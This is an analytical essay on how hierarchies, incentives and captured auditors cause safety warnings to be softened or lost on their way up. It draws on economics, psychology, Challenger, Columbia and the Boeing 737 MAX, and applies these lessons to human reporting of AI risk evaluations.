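Suppose a researcher's tests score the help a model gives with pathogens at 60 out of 100, and she hears that the chief executive expects about 20. If she thinks her standing depends on agreement, she might report 40. The chief executive would probably count the 40 as independent support for a low figure, although it partly reflects the chief executive's own opinion.

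The assumption that nobody learns the true number is fairly realistic for AI risks. If no one tries to misuse them, a model that helps a great deal with pathogens may look the same for years as one that helps very little. McKee notes a similar difficulty in rewarding intelligence analysts for accuracy, because confirmation often comes long after the report.

Prendergast concludes that a company may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest, even though they then have less reason to work hard. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) similarly expect companies to make pay less sensitive to performance and to allocate rewards by bureaucratic rules when supervisors favour some subordinates over others. The alternative of checking supervisors' decisions directly has drawbacks, one of which is that it too can create yes men.

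Overcoming Bias raises an objection to the model. A boss who wanted honest estimates would keep quiet until the work was finished, yet real bosses surrounded by yes men usually make their opinions clear. One explanation it offers is that these bosses also have bosses, who judge them partly by whether their staff agree with them. If so, the pressure to conform is stronger than in the model, because middle managers want their staff to agree with them. But a reader commented that disagreeing with management was more fashionable in the "admittedly abnormal" places where he had worked, partly because engineers liked to look cleverer than their managers. AI research teams may well be like that, but the comment is one person's impression.

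Leaders' views can also influence a finding before anyone reports it. McKee argues that because collecting data costs money, senior officials decide which questions get investigated. Analysts who want promotion then select and interpret the data to fit their superiors' theory. He blames this for the mistaken American intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Luis Garicano and Richard Posner, whom he criticises, place more of the blame lower down, on staff and agencies that compete with one another by overselling, withholding or delaying information. Both accounts give promotion a large part in the failure. McKee's is more worrying for an AI developer because it implies that some tests never happen, and an auditor with complete records of the other tests would not find what was missing.

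### Rewarding a number

Judging people by a measured result is one way to avoid vague wording and flattery, but this creates another problem. *Campbell's law*, which comes from the work of the American psychologist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, holds that the more people rely on a number for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor.

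McKee mentions the well-known case of some Chicago teachers who changed their pupils' answers to raise their classes' scores on a standardized test. To catch them, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt first worked out how a cheating teacher would behave. Such a teacher has little time and wants to avoid notice, so would probably fill in a block of answers in the middle of the test. They then searched the results for that pattern.

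AI developers use scores too, and the people who want a low score don't have to falsify anything. Suppose a score above 50 on the pathogen test would require new safeguards, and the first run gives 46. The team could stop there instead of trying harder to draw out the model's full ability, grade doubtful answers as failures, or leave out a set of questions that gave odd results. Each choice may be defensible, and the reported score would be accurate, but that score would no longer show how much the model can help.

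Stockfisch (1976) describes a similar temptation in *Analysis of Bureaucratic Behavior*, a summary of work for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Bureaucrats discover that they can control an analytical model's results through the data they put into it. They also have less reason to learn about their own work if outsiders could use what they learn to cut their budget. In a separate report for DARPA, the US defence research agency, Stockfisch argues that such information won't improve until people recognise that its quality depends on the incentives to produce it.

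If a developer relies on a written argument, as Anthropic now does, staff have no single score to push down. But wording is harder to verify than a score, so readers have more trouble telling whether incentives have shaped what staff report.

### Do taller hierarchies really pass up less?

Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz predicted in 1986 that more layers would mean more information, contrary to what some other economists expect. A good idea is lost if a middle manager rejects it, but a superior can still stop a bad idea that the manager sends up. The more superiors there are to recheck an idea, the safer it is to send up a doubtful one. By the same reasoning, a team lead should be quite willing to send up a doubtful warning, because the Safety Advisory Group will examine it.

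*Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) tested this prediction with company records and a laboratory experiment. The records came from a European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. In 2006 the company invited all of them to suggest improvements, and it collected their ideas until 2008. Middle managers judged whether each idea was useless, useful locally, or possibly useful across their business unit. Ideas in the last category went to the managers' superiors.

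Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed 9,765 of these ideas. They measured how tall and top-heavy each business unit was, and controlled for other differences such as the subject and length of an idea, the manager's age and the size of the unit. Managers in more hierarchical units passed fewer ideas up. One more manager at the second-highest level was associated with roughly 10% fewer ideas being passed up. Hierarchy had no visible effect on decisions about local usefulness, which the managers made with colleagues at their own level. This suggests that the managers were reacting to their superiors, not just judging ideas more harshly in general.

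These managers had little reason to hide anything, because they were judging other people's ideas and the employees who submitted them didn't know who the judges were. The result is some evidence that hierarchy can reduce what people pass upward even without the motives a team lead has.

The evidence has a large gap, though, because the managers all belonged to one of three business units, and the measure of hierarchy was the same for everyone in a unit. Any other difference between the units could therefore have produced the result. Reitzig and Maciejovsky checked and rejected several other explanations, but they accept that something they didn't measure could have biased it.

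Their experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions at random. Sixty students each played a middle manager sorting ten ideas per round, of which five were worth pursuing. They had enough money to find out the exact quality of six ideas and could keep whatever they didn't spend. They had one computer-simulated superior in some rounds and two in others. They shared in the organisation's profits, which fell whenever it rejected a good idea or adopted a bad one.

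After 20 rounds, the students split into three groups. One group carried on as before. The second paid a fine whenever they passed a bad idea upward, representing fear of a superior's criticism. The third paid a fee for every idea they passed upward, good or bad. The fee stood for the trouble of answering further questions, and Reitzig and Maciejovsky use it to represent employees' sense that they have no control over what happens next.

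| Group | Average number of ideas passed up, out of ten | Effect of a second superior |
|---|---|---|
| No fine or fee | 5.68 | A slight rise, too small to distinguish from chance |
| Fine for passing up a bad idea | 5.43 | About 0.2 fewer than in the first group's pattern, and only weakly significant |
| Fee for every idea passed up | 4.40 | About 2 fewer than in the first group's pattern |

The fee had a much larger effect than the fine. If companies are similar, the extra work that follows a report discourages managers more than the risk of being wrong. But Reitzig and Maciejovsky set the fine and the fee so that students with two superiors would earn more by reporting less. The experiment shows that people respond to such deterrents when they exist, but not how strong the deterrents are in a real company.

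An earlier pilot study also gives some support to Sah and Stiglitz. Undergraduates in engineering and science passed more ideas upward when they had more superiors, as long as there was no fine or fee. Once Reitzig and Maciejovsky introduced these costs, the same students became more cautious too. Technically trained staff at an AI developer might therefore use their superiors as a second check if they had little to lose by reporting.

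All of this concerns ideas for improving products, and the study didn't test warnings. Hierarchy could well have a larger effect on warnings about a dangerous model, because they are less welcome than product ideas and people are often reluctant to carry bad news.

### What a developer could change

The number of links is probably the easiest assumption to change. If the warning in the earlier example passed through two links instead of five, leaders who heard nothing could put the probability of a problem at about 3.8%, almost as low as with the independent auditor. Downs expected organisations to need redundant channels and ways around the middle levels, because leaders cannot otherwise check how much the official channel distorts. A developer that opens such a route may face some of the recruitment problem in Friebel and Raith's model.

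A company can also make reports verifiable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie about it. Withholding then tends to fail, because if the lead could prove that a result was good but says nothing, the chief executive will assume it was bad. A lead with a fairly good result will therefore reveal it, and so will a lead with a slightly worse one, until only the worst results stay hidden and everyone can guess what they are. This depends on the chief executive knowing that the lead has a result, which a developer could ensure by registering each test before it begins and recording every run in a log that the lead can't delete.

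Bias is harder to remove. The company can stop linking the lead's pay and promotion to the launch date, but staff who own shares would still gain from a launch. Even a partial reduction would help, since halving the bias from 0.1 to 0.05 in the cheap-talk example raises the share of uncertainty removed from 63% to 81%. The company could instead hire people who already agree with its leaders. Downs thought organisations preferred this to changing their members' goals. Reports to the leadership would then be more informative, but the bias between the company and the public would remain, and it might grow because fewer people inside would want to object.

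Another possibility is to let the informed person decide. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes conditions in which a minister does best to give full authority to a knowledgeable senior official. In the cheap-talk example with a bias of 0.1, the chief executive's average squared error is about 0.031 if she decides after hearing the lead, but only 0.01 if the lead decides. Delegation makes sense for an AI developer only if the person given authority doesn't want a launch much more than the public would, so the case for letting safety staff delay a release is stronger than the case for letting a product manager approve one.

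Leaders can reduce the yes-men problem by keeping their expectations to themselves until the results are in. This takes almost no effort, but staff who know the planned release date can still guess what the leaders hope to hear. The company could also give the extra work that follows an alarming result to a different team. If the experiment with the students is any guide, this would do more to encourage managers to report than promising not to punish their mistakes would.

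A developer can do little to learn the true size of a risk sooner, and that delay forces the boss in Prendergast's model to reward agreement. But the developer can find out sooner whether a report fairly described what the researcher saw. Tullock's preferred way to supervise a hierarchy, of those Econlib lists from his work, was to review subordinates' work at random and without warning. The company could pick a few findings each quarter and have someone outside the reporting line repeat the original analysis. The lead would then have a reason to make reports match the evidence as well as the chief executive's opinion.

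## How honest staff come to report less than they know

In the economists' models, a team lead softens a finding because it benefits them. People also hold back bad news when they gain nothing by it. Psychologists have studied this habit since 1970 and call it the *MUM effect*, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people avoid passing on a message simply because it is bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they told participants that the study was about comparing deodorants. While each participant worked, an experimenter announced that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once for some very good news or, in the other version, some very bad news. The experimenters then left, and an accomplice playing Lester walked in.

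*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told Lester there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also told him it was good. When the news was bad, only 26% told him it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. The participants had not caused the news, and Lester had no power over them. Both groups said they felt equally responsible for passing the message on.

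Participants in this experiment could leave out the important part without lying, by saying only "you should phone home". In the pathogen example, a researcher does much the same if she writes to her team lead that "some results are in and we should talk".

Two years later, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague tested whether it matters who is listening. Participants sat in a waiting room with two people, one of whom expected news. Both went out, a call came with the news, and one of them returned. When the person with no stake in the news returned, 85% of participants reported the call and whether the news was good or bad. When the person concerned returned, all of them passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. By this logic, a colleague on another team may hear about the pathogen result before the lead whose launch depends on it. An auditor with no interest in the launch might also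 get a fuller answer than the lead.

Psychologists disagree about whether people hesitate to deliver bad news because they dread upsetting the listener or because they worry about how they will look. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to give test results to someone who, they were told, either could or could not see them through a two-way mirror. Participants were slower with bad results than with good ones only when they believed they could be seen, which suggests that the hesitation is partly a display. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) points instead to concern for the listener. Students imagined that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam result and that the friend had asked about it. Their reluctance to share it averaged 5.44 out of 7 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted this reluctance far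 better than fear of blame did.

The disagreement affects how much an anonymous hotline should help. It should help a good deal if staff mainly fear how they will look, and less if they mainly don't want to spoil a colleague's launch. But Dibble's students were imagining an exam among friends, which is a poor guide to an office. An employee with bad news for a manager probably has more reason to fear blame than those students did.

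People can also change bad news as they deliver it. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, watched people tell others their scores on a bogus test. The people giving the scores questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. A researcher could do the same in good faith, because a small sample is a real reason for doubt, but her reports would still mislead if she raised that doubt only about alarming results. In a further experiment, people took longest to report low scores, less time to report middling ones and least to report high ones. A manager may therefore hear good results first, and may have to make a decision before the bad ones arrive.

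A clear duty to report might prevent some of this. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers and told them to pass a vice president's budget decisions to the supervisors below them. The students chose face-to-face meetings for bad news significantly more often than memos or phone calls, although the researchers had expected them to keep their distance by using memos. The students were role-playing, and the news was going down the hierarchy, so this is weak evidence about reports to superiors. But if a duty to report leads staff to raise problems in person instead of staying silent, an auditor who compares documents will find no trace of the warning. Dibble cites a 1999 experiment by Sussman and Sproull in which people delivered bad news more fully, and with less distortion, by email. So asking for alarming results in writing would probably produce both a better message and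 a record of it.

### How silence spreads

Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley call it the *hierarchical mum effect* when employees keep quiet or equivocate because they are reluctant to disagree with a supervisor. In *Can we talk?*, Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect by surveying employees of a large healthcare organisation across three weeks. They counted both outright withholding and vague reports that left out the "dirty details". Employees on good terms with their manager tended to feel empowered, and those who felt empowered withheld less. The difference was larger where people were less preoccupied with the bottom line.

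The employees were describing their own behaviour, and someone who resents a manager might both feel powerless and be readier to admit to holding things back. There is better evidence that staff are reluctant to report bad news than that any particular remedy works, and other studies disagree about how much their relationship with the boss matters. *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations* describes a survey of senior civilian staff of the US Army that found no conclusive link between that relationship and their inclination to distort bad news. The Decision Lab summarises a 1986 study by Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani that did find a link, among more than 300 employees of a public utility. Employees distorted less if they trusted their supervisors and more if they were unsure what their job required.

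Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, tried to explain why a whole workforce might keep quiet about a problem that most of it can see. Their account is a theory, and they start with the managers:

1. Managers dislike criticism, and many assume without saying so that employees are out for themselves, that management knows best and that agreement is healthy.
2. They therefore keep decisions to themselves, set up few ways for staff to comment, and react badly to the comments they do get.
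3. Employees compare notes and conclude that speaking up is pointless, dangerous or both.
4. New employees learn this from colleagues and never test it for themselves.

By the fourth step, staff no longer stay silent because of how anyone feels about a particular piece of news. Their silence can also outlast the manager who caused it, because a successor who would welcome criticism receives none and may assume that staff are content.

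Some evidence supports the third step. Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found in a laboratory experiment and two surveys that feeling powerless plays a key part in employees' silence, according to NYU Stern's summary. This fits Reitzig and Maciejovsky's experiment, in which the fee for reporting deterred students more than the fine did.

Middle managers may be the most reluctant to report problems. Allwork.Space's *Middle Managers Feel The Least Safe At Work, New Global Study Finds* (2025) covers a Harvard Business Review survey of 1,160 managers. Middle managers felt less safe admitting mistakes or sharing bad news than the executives above them or the teams below them. If AI developers are similar, a researcher might speak freely to her team lead, but the lead might still say little to the next person up.

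### What a low count of problems means

Amy Edmondson (1996), who studies organisations, expected to show that well-led hospital teams make fewer mistakes with drugs, but she found that they had higher error rates. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* reports that trained investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts, visited each unit daily and collected confidential reports, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff about their unit and its nurse manager. The error rate correlated at 0.74 with staff ratings of the manager's coaching, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings match exactly.

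The result held when Edmondson allowed for the possibility that better teams had sicker patients. She concluded that the better teams were more willing to report their errors. The best evidence comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators learned of them. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that also turned up in the charts, which is too low to distinguish from chance. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking was close to the ranking by errors, with one unit clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

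Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson acknowledges that she could not separate errors made from errors detected. Her data therefore can't show that the open units were safer, but they do illustrate why a raw count of reported errors is hard to interpret. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 90% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%. The first reports 18 errors and the second reports 8, so the second looks more than twice as safe even though it made twice as many errors.

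A low count of reported problems can thus mean safety or fear, and a manager can't tell which from the count alone. An AI developer whose test teams have raised few concerns this quarter has the same problem. It needs a second count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak, such as the one the hospital charts partly provided. Anthropic's search through its old test records, which turned up break-ins that nobody had reported, was a check of this kind. If the records contain many more problems than staff reported, the low count wasn't a sign of safety.

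### The warning about Challenger

The company Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel rocket boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of *Challenger*'s boosters, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission then took evidence from almost everyone involved, which makes this one of the best-documented cases of a warning that stopped partway up a reporting line.

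That reporting line ran from Thiokol's engineers to their managers, then to the booster managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, then to the shuttle programme's manager in Houston, and finally to NASA headquarters.

Engineers first saw that hot gas had eroded an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had got past the first of the two rings in a joint. That July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in writing that the problem could kill a crew. Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the erosion in August, so the agency's leaders knew the seals had a problem. But the commission found that the officials above Marshall did not know Marshall had classified the problem seriously enough to place a formal constraint on further launches, or that it had then waived the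 constraint for six flights in a row.

Severe cold was forecast the evening before the launch, and Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with Marshall's managers. The engineers recommended against launching if the joints were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any previous flight. Marshall's managers objected strongly. One said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

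Thiokol's team left the line to confer for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again. A senior executive then told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone had further comments, and none of the engineers in Utah spoke. They had already objected twice and lost, so they had good reason to think a third attempt would be pointless.

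The Marshall managers told their own centre's director about the discussion early the next morning. They did not tell the programme manager in Houston or the headquarters official who gave the final approval. They testified that the matter belonged at their level, that they had resolved it, and that the temperature broke no formal launch rule. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials above them would have launched if they had known all the facts.

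Some of the evidence those officials needed never reached them because nobody had put it together. The engineers' charts showed only flights with seal damage, including one launched at 75°F, so Marshall could reply that the damage didn't depend on temperature. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage after all four launches below 65°F but after only three of about twenty warmer ones. The engineers were right to worry, but they had not yet made this comparison, which was their best argument.

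### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He pointed out that the managers' figure for the risk of losing a shuttle meant that NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The working engineers' estimate of the risk was about a thousand times higher. He also collected estimates for the main engines, which were unrelated to the O-rings.

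| Who made the estimate | Loss of a shuttle | Failure of a mission because of the main engines |
|---|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Working engineers | About 1 in 100 | |
| Engineers at Marshall | | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and NASA lost two, or about 1 in 68.

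The Decision Lab suggests that engineers and their bosses each made the figure a little more optimistic as they passed it up. Feynman's numbers don't fit that explanation well, because Rocketdyne's engineers, who were furthest from the top, were more optimistic than Marshall's. NASA also didn't start from engineers' estimates when it defended its low figure for the boosters in writing. It argued that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If managers took their number from what a crewed vehicle ought to achieve, nobody had to distort a report to produce it, and the engineers' estimates simply didn't replace it.

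He suggested that managers might have been exaggerating the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or might have sincerely believed their figure, which would mean they had hardly communicated with their own engineers. Writers on the accident have argued ever since about which explanation is closer to the truth.

### Gradual acceptance or a gamble on the schedule

Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers were sincere. She expected to find that they had broken rules to keep to the schedule, but concluded that they had followed them. She calls what went wrong the *normalization of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no harm. After each flight with damaged seals, engineers and managers acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk. The next flight then came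 back safely, and the damage they had accepted became the baseline for judging the next case.

Feynman described the same reasoning. The gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of its radius, and an experiment had shown that a ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, Feynman wrote, the design has failed and there is no safety factor. Officials predicted the erosion with a formula fitted to scattered data, in which some points were twice as high as the curve.

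He found a similar drift in the engines, where cracks appeared in turbine blades. The original rule required two samples to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. NASA dropped the doubling and set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had first found cracks. Finally, officials argued that a crack wasn't a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

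Safe flights were much weaker evidence than NASA took them to be. Before the *Challenger* accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of such a run was 79% if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000. Someone who had first thought the two figures equally likely should then have given the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 a probability of only 56%.

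Vaughan adds *structural secrecy*, in which the way an organisation divides its work can hide information without anybody intending it. Specialists see only their own part, each review before a launch is shorter than the last, and rules define what counts as worth reporting. The Marshall managers' testimony fits this well. On her account, they kept the teleconference to themselves because the procedures did not require them to report it.

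Vaughan's evidence is more than 100,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of the official investigators' interviews, and her own interviews. It is most persuasive on the years from 1981 to 1985, when even the worried engineers had agreed to keep flying. But the people who accepted the risk also wrote most of the documents, and by the time she interviewed them they had every reason to remember being sincere. The case was also studied because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often the same habits do no harm.

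Another reading is that managers knowingly traded safety for the schedule. NASA had flown nine times in 1985 and planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. Thiokol depended on NASA for an important contract, and the commission concluded that its managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer. The evidence for this reading comes mainly from one evening: the half-hour Thiokol spent off the conference call, the remark about hats, and the testimony of Boisjoly and other engineers that Marshall had reversed the usual burden of proof. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but the engineers believed that they were being made to show that this one was unsafe.

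Normalization alone doesn't explain the evening well, because the engineers had stopped treating the risk as normal and had said so. A deliberate gamble doesn't explain it well either. Losing a shuttle would delay NASA far more than waiting a day for warmer weather, so a manager who believed the engineers' warning would have had little to gain by launching. Most plausibly, the schedule affected how much proof managers demanded, and after years of safe returns they didn't think they were gambling. Vaughan allows for something close to this, since she counts pressure to produce as part of the culture everyone worked in.

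For an AI developer, the difference affects which remedies would work. Punishment and personal liability might deter managers who knowingly gamble, but they would do less for managers who have honestly moved the baseline. Those managers might instead need a safety threshold written down before the results come in, which they cannot quietly revise.

### Columbia as a test of the reforms

After 1986, NASA redesigned the joint, set up a safety office at headquarters and changed how it approved launches. The new joint worked, and the shuttle flew 87 more times without a loss. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing of the shuttle *Columbia*. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the seven astronauts died.

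The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam loss had a history much like that of the O-rings. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam that could damage the shuttle, but it had shed foam on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Because the shuttles had returned from those flights, managers came to treat foam loss as a maintenance matter. The board also found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for their funding, and concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the Challenger accident.

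The board's conclusion supports Vaughan, but it is not fully independent of her, because she worked with the board on its report. The documents and emails from the flight are better evidence. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

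The reporting line did better than in 1986 in one respect, because the flight's senior managers knew within days that the foam had struck the wing. But they did not know how worried the engineers were, and they asked whether the pictures were strictly necessary. The engineers could not prove that they were without first seeing them. A researcher would be in the same position if she needed three more weeks to find out whether a pathogen result was serious, and her team lead wanted proof that it was serious before allowing her the time.

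## The case that outside checkers are drawn into the same chain

When *Columbia* flew, NASA's safety staff still depended for funding on the programme whose risks they were supposed to judge. Outside testers can depend on an AI developer in a similar way, because the developer usually chooses them, often pays them, and decides which systems, records and staff they may see. Critics of outside checks argue that these terms make the testers part of the company's own reporting line.

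Suppose the developer in the pathogen example asks an outside evaluator to check the researcher's result. The evaluator spends three weeks working with the team lead, hopes to test the next model too, and shows the company a draft before publishing. By then the evaluator has much the same reasons as the lead to write "minor" instead of "meaningful". Readers will probably trust the evaluator's version more, because it comes from outside. If directors count it as a second opinion, they repeat the mistake of relying on a consultant who has read only what reached the chief executive.

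### Why a supervisor sides with the people supervised

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; revised version published 1986) sets out a simple economic model of how this happens. An agent does the work, a supervisor watches the agent, and a principal at the top relies on the supervisor's reports. In Tirole's example, the agent makes parts in a factory, and the supervisor counts the faulty ones in a sample.

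If nobody can make side deals, the principal can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves the supervisor nothing to gain by lying, and pay the worker according to the supervisor's count of faults. But the worker then earns more when the count is low, and if side deals are possible, the worker can share that gain with the supervisor in return for understating the faults. In the extreme case, the report is the principal's only information about quality, and the supervisor can always understate the faults. The reports are then worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire a supervisor.

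When an outside evaluator checks an AI model, the public or a regulator is the principal, the developer is the agent and the evaluator is the supervisor. A fixed fee doesn't protect the evaluator from influence. If a bad finding would delay a launch and cost the developer $50 million, the developer gains from doing the evaluator any favour that gets the finding softened and costs less than $50 million.

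The 1986 version is less bleak because the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. The principal can therefore get the evidence by paying the supervisor more to report a bad finding than the agent would pay to hide it. That would be expensive here, and nobody offers evaluators tens of millions of dollars for an alarming result.

The favours are seldom cash, because a bribe would be evidence of the deal. Tirole mentions defence contractors who hire officials they have dealt with and can always claim to have wanted their talent. An AI developer could offer an outside checker early access to its next model, a larger contract or a job, each of which also has an innocent explanation.

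Tirole also explains why the supervisor tends to side with the agent rather than the principal. The agent knows roughly what the supervisor saw, so the agent can tell whether the supervisor has kept their bargain. In the pathogen example, the team lead can compare what the evaluator saw with what the evaluator wrote, but the public can't. Such bargains take time to develop, so Tirole expected organisations to keep these relationships short, for instance by moving supervisors around or hiring consultants for single jobs. He thought independent auditors would help but called them "not fool-proof", since somebody would have to watch them too.

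He described some of his evidence as "casual empiricism". The best of it comes from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and told their superiors little about what went on in their workshops.

### Auditors who believe their own reports

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most compromised auditors don't realize they are compromised, unlike the supervisor in Tirole's model, who knows that he is hiding something. They describe a process of *moral seduction*, in which the pressures to slant a conclusion build so gradually that the auditor never notices giving in to them.

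Researchers have studied the firms that check company accounts. American law requires listed companies to have an outside auditor, but the company pays for the audit, and its managers have usually been able to choose the auditor and replace one who displeases them. Auditors often go on to work for their clients. The big accounting firms also sold their clients other services, such as consulting, which by 1999 brought in 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits.

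Moore and colleagues suggest that an auditor could go wrong like this:

1. In the first year, the auditor lets through an accounting practice at the very edge of the rules.
2. The next year, the client goes slightly past the edge. An objection would cast doubt on last year's decision, so the auditor looks away.
3. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear breach and hopes that the client will fix it before the next audit.
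4. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they have done.

This resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA, except that here it is the outsider's standards that drift. The sequence is a hypothesis based on laboratory research about how people defend their earlier decisions, not on the records of an actual audit.

Research has also found that people indulge their biases more when they only have to approve or reject somebody else's proposal than when they have to make their own. An evaluator who comments on the developer's draft assessment is therefore likely to be more biased than one who writes an assessment before seeing the draft.

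*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports later experiments in which people's judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public ones, so they seem to have believed what they reported.

If most of the bias is sincere, some popular remedies will do little. Auditors who believe their own reports won't expect punishment for fraud, so the threat of it won't deter them, and investigators who search their emails for an admission won't find one. Disclosing the conflict of interest may not help either. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that advisers can give more biased advice when the listener knows about the conflict, and that listeners struggle to correct for it. So when a system card notes that the developer paid the evaluator,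 readers learn about the conflict but may still be misled by the evaluation.

Evidence from real audits is weaker than evidence from the laboratory. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that studies disagree about whether consulting fees bias auditors and whether forcing companies to change auditors improves audits. They have only indirect evidence that companies' power to hire and fire their auditors lowers audit quality. Their theory is a good reason to distrust an auditor's assurances of independence, but it doesn't show how wrong the accounts are likely to be.

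They propose that auditing firms should only do audits, and should serve for a fixed term, perhaps five years, during which the client can't dismiss them. The board's audit committee would choose the firm, whose staff could not take jobs with the client. They also describe Joshua Ronen's alternative, in which companies buy insurance against errors in their accounts and the insurer hires the auditor. The insurer wants an accurate audit because it pays for mistakes. This would work less well for the worst AI risks, where the damage could exceed what an insurer could pay.

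Checkers may resist changes meant to make them more independent. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, proposed banning auditors from selling many other services to their clients. The accounting firms lobbied hard, and 46 members of Congress called or wrote to the commission's chairman to question the plan. The commission settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors. In 2002, after the scandal at the energy company Enron helped bring down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, Congress passed a stricter law that still left gaps.

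### Checking the paperwork

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that even an independent auditor can check the wrong thing. Auditing in Britain had by then spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor can't easily judge whether a hospital treats its patients well, so the auditor checks whether the hospital has a system for monitoring quality and whether its records show staff using it. The hospital learns to keep records that an auditor can check. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" because they reassure outsiders but reveal little about how well patients are treated.

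Reviews of AI safety could easily have the same problem. A reviewer can confirm that a developer held the meetings and wrote the assessments its safety framework requires, but confirming that the model is safe is much harder. Anthropic's outside review of whether it followed its own procedures is the sort of check Power had in mind. It still has some value, because a developer that skipped a required test will have trouble hiding that from a reviewer who asks for the results. Power's argument also rests more on interpretation than on measurement, so it doesn't show how often good paperwork hides bad practice.

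### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). In both cases, a failed sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

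The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), relies on manufacturers' own employees for much of the work of approving new aircraft. These *authorized representatives* act for the FAA, but Boeing employed and managed the ones who worked on the 737 MAX. The rationale is that company engineers know the aircraft best, which is the same argument that defenders of internal reports make. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls the practice nearly universal among manufacturers.

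Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. CBS News reported that having to provide this training could have cost Boeing up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. Boeing therefore had a strong reason not to present MCAS as new.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives an account of who knew what. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after the committee's 18-month investigation.

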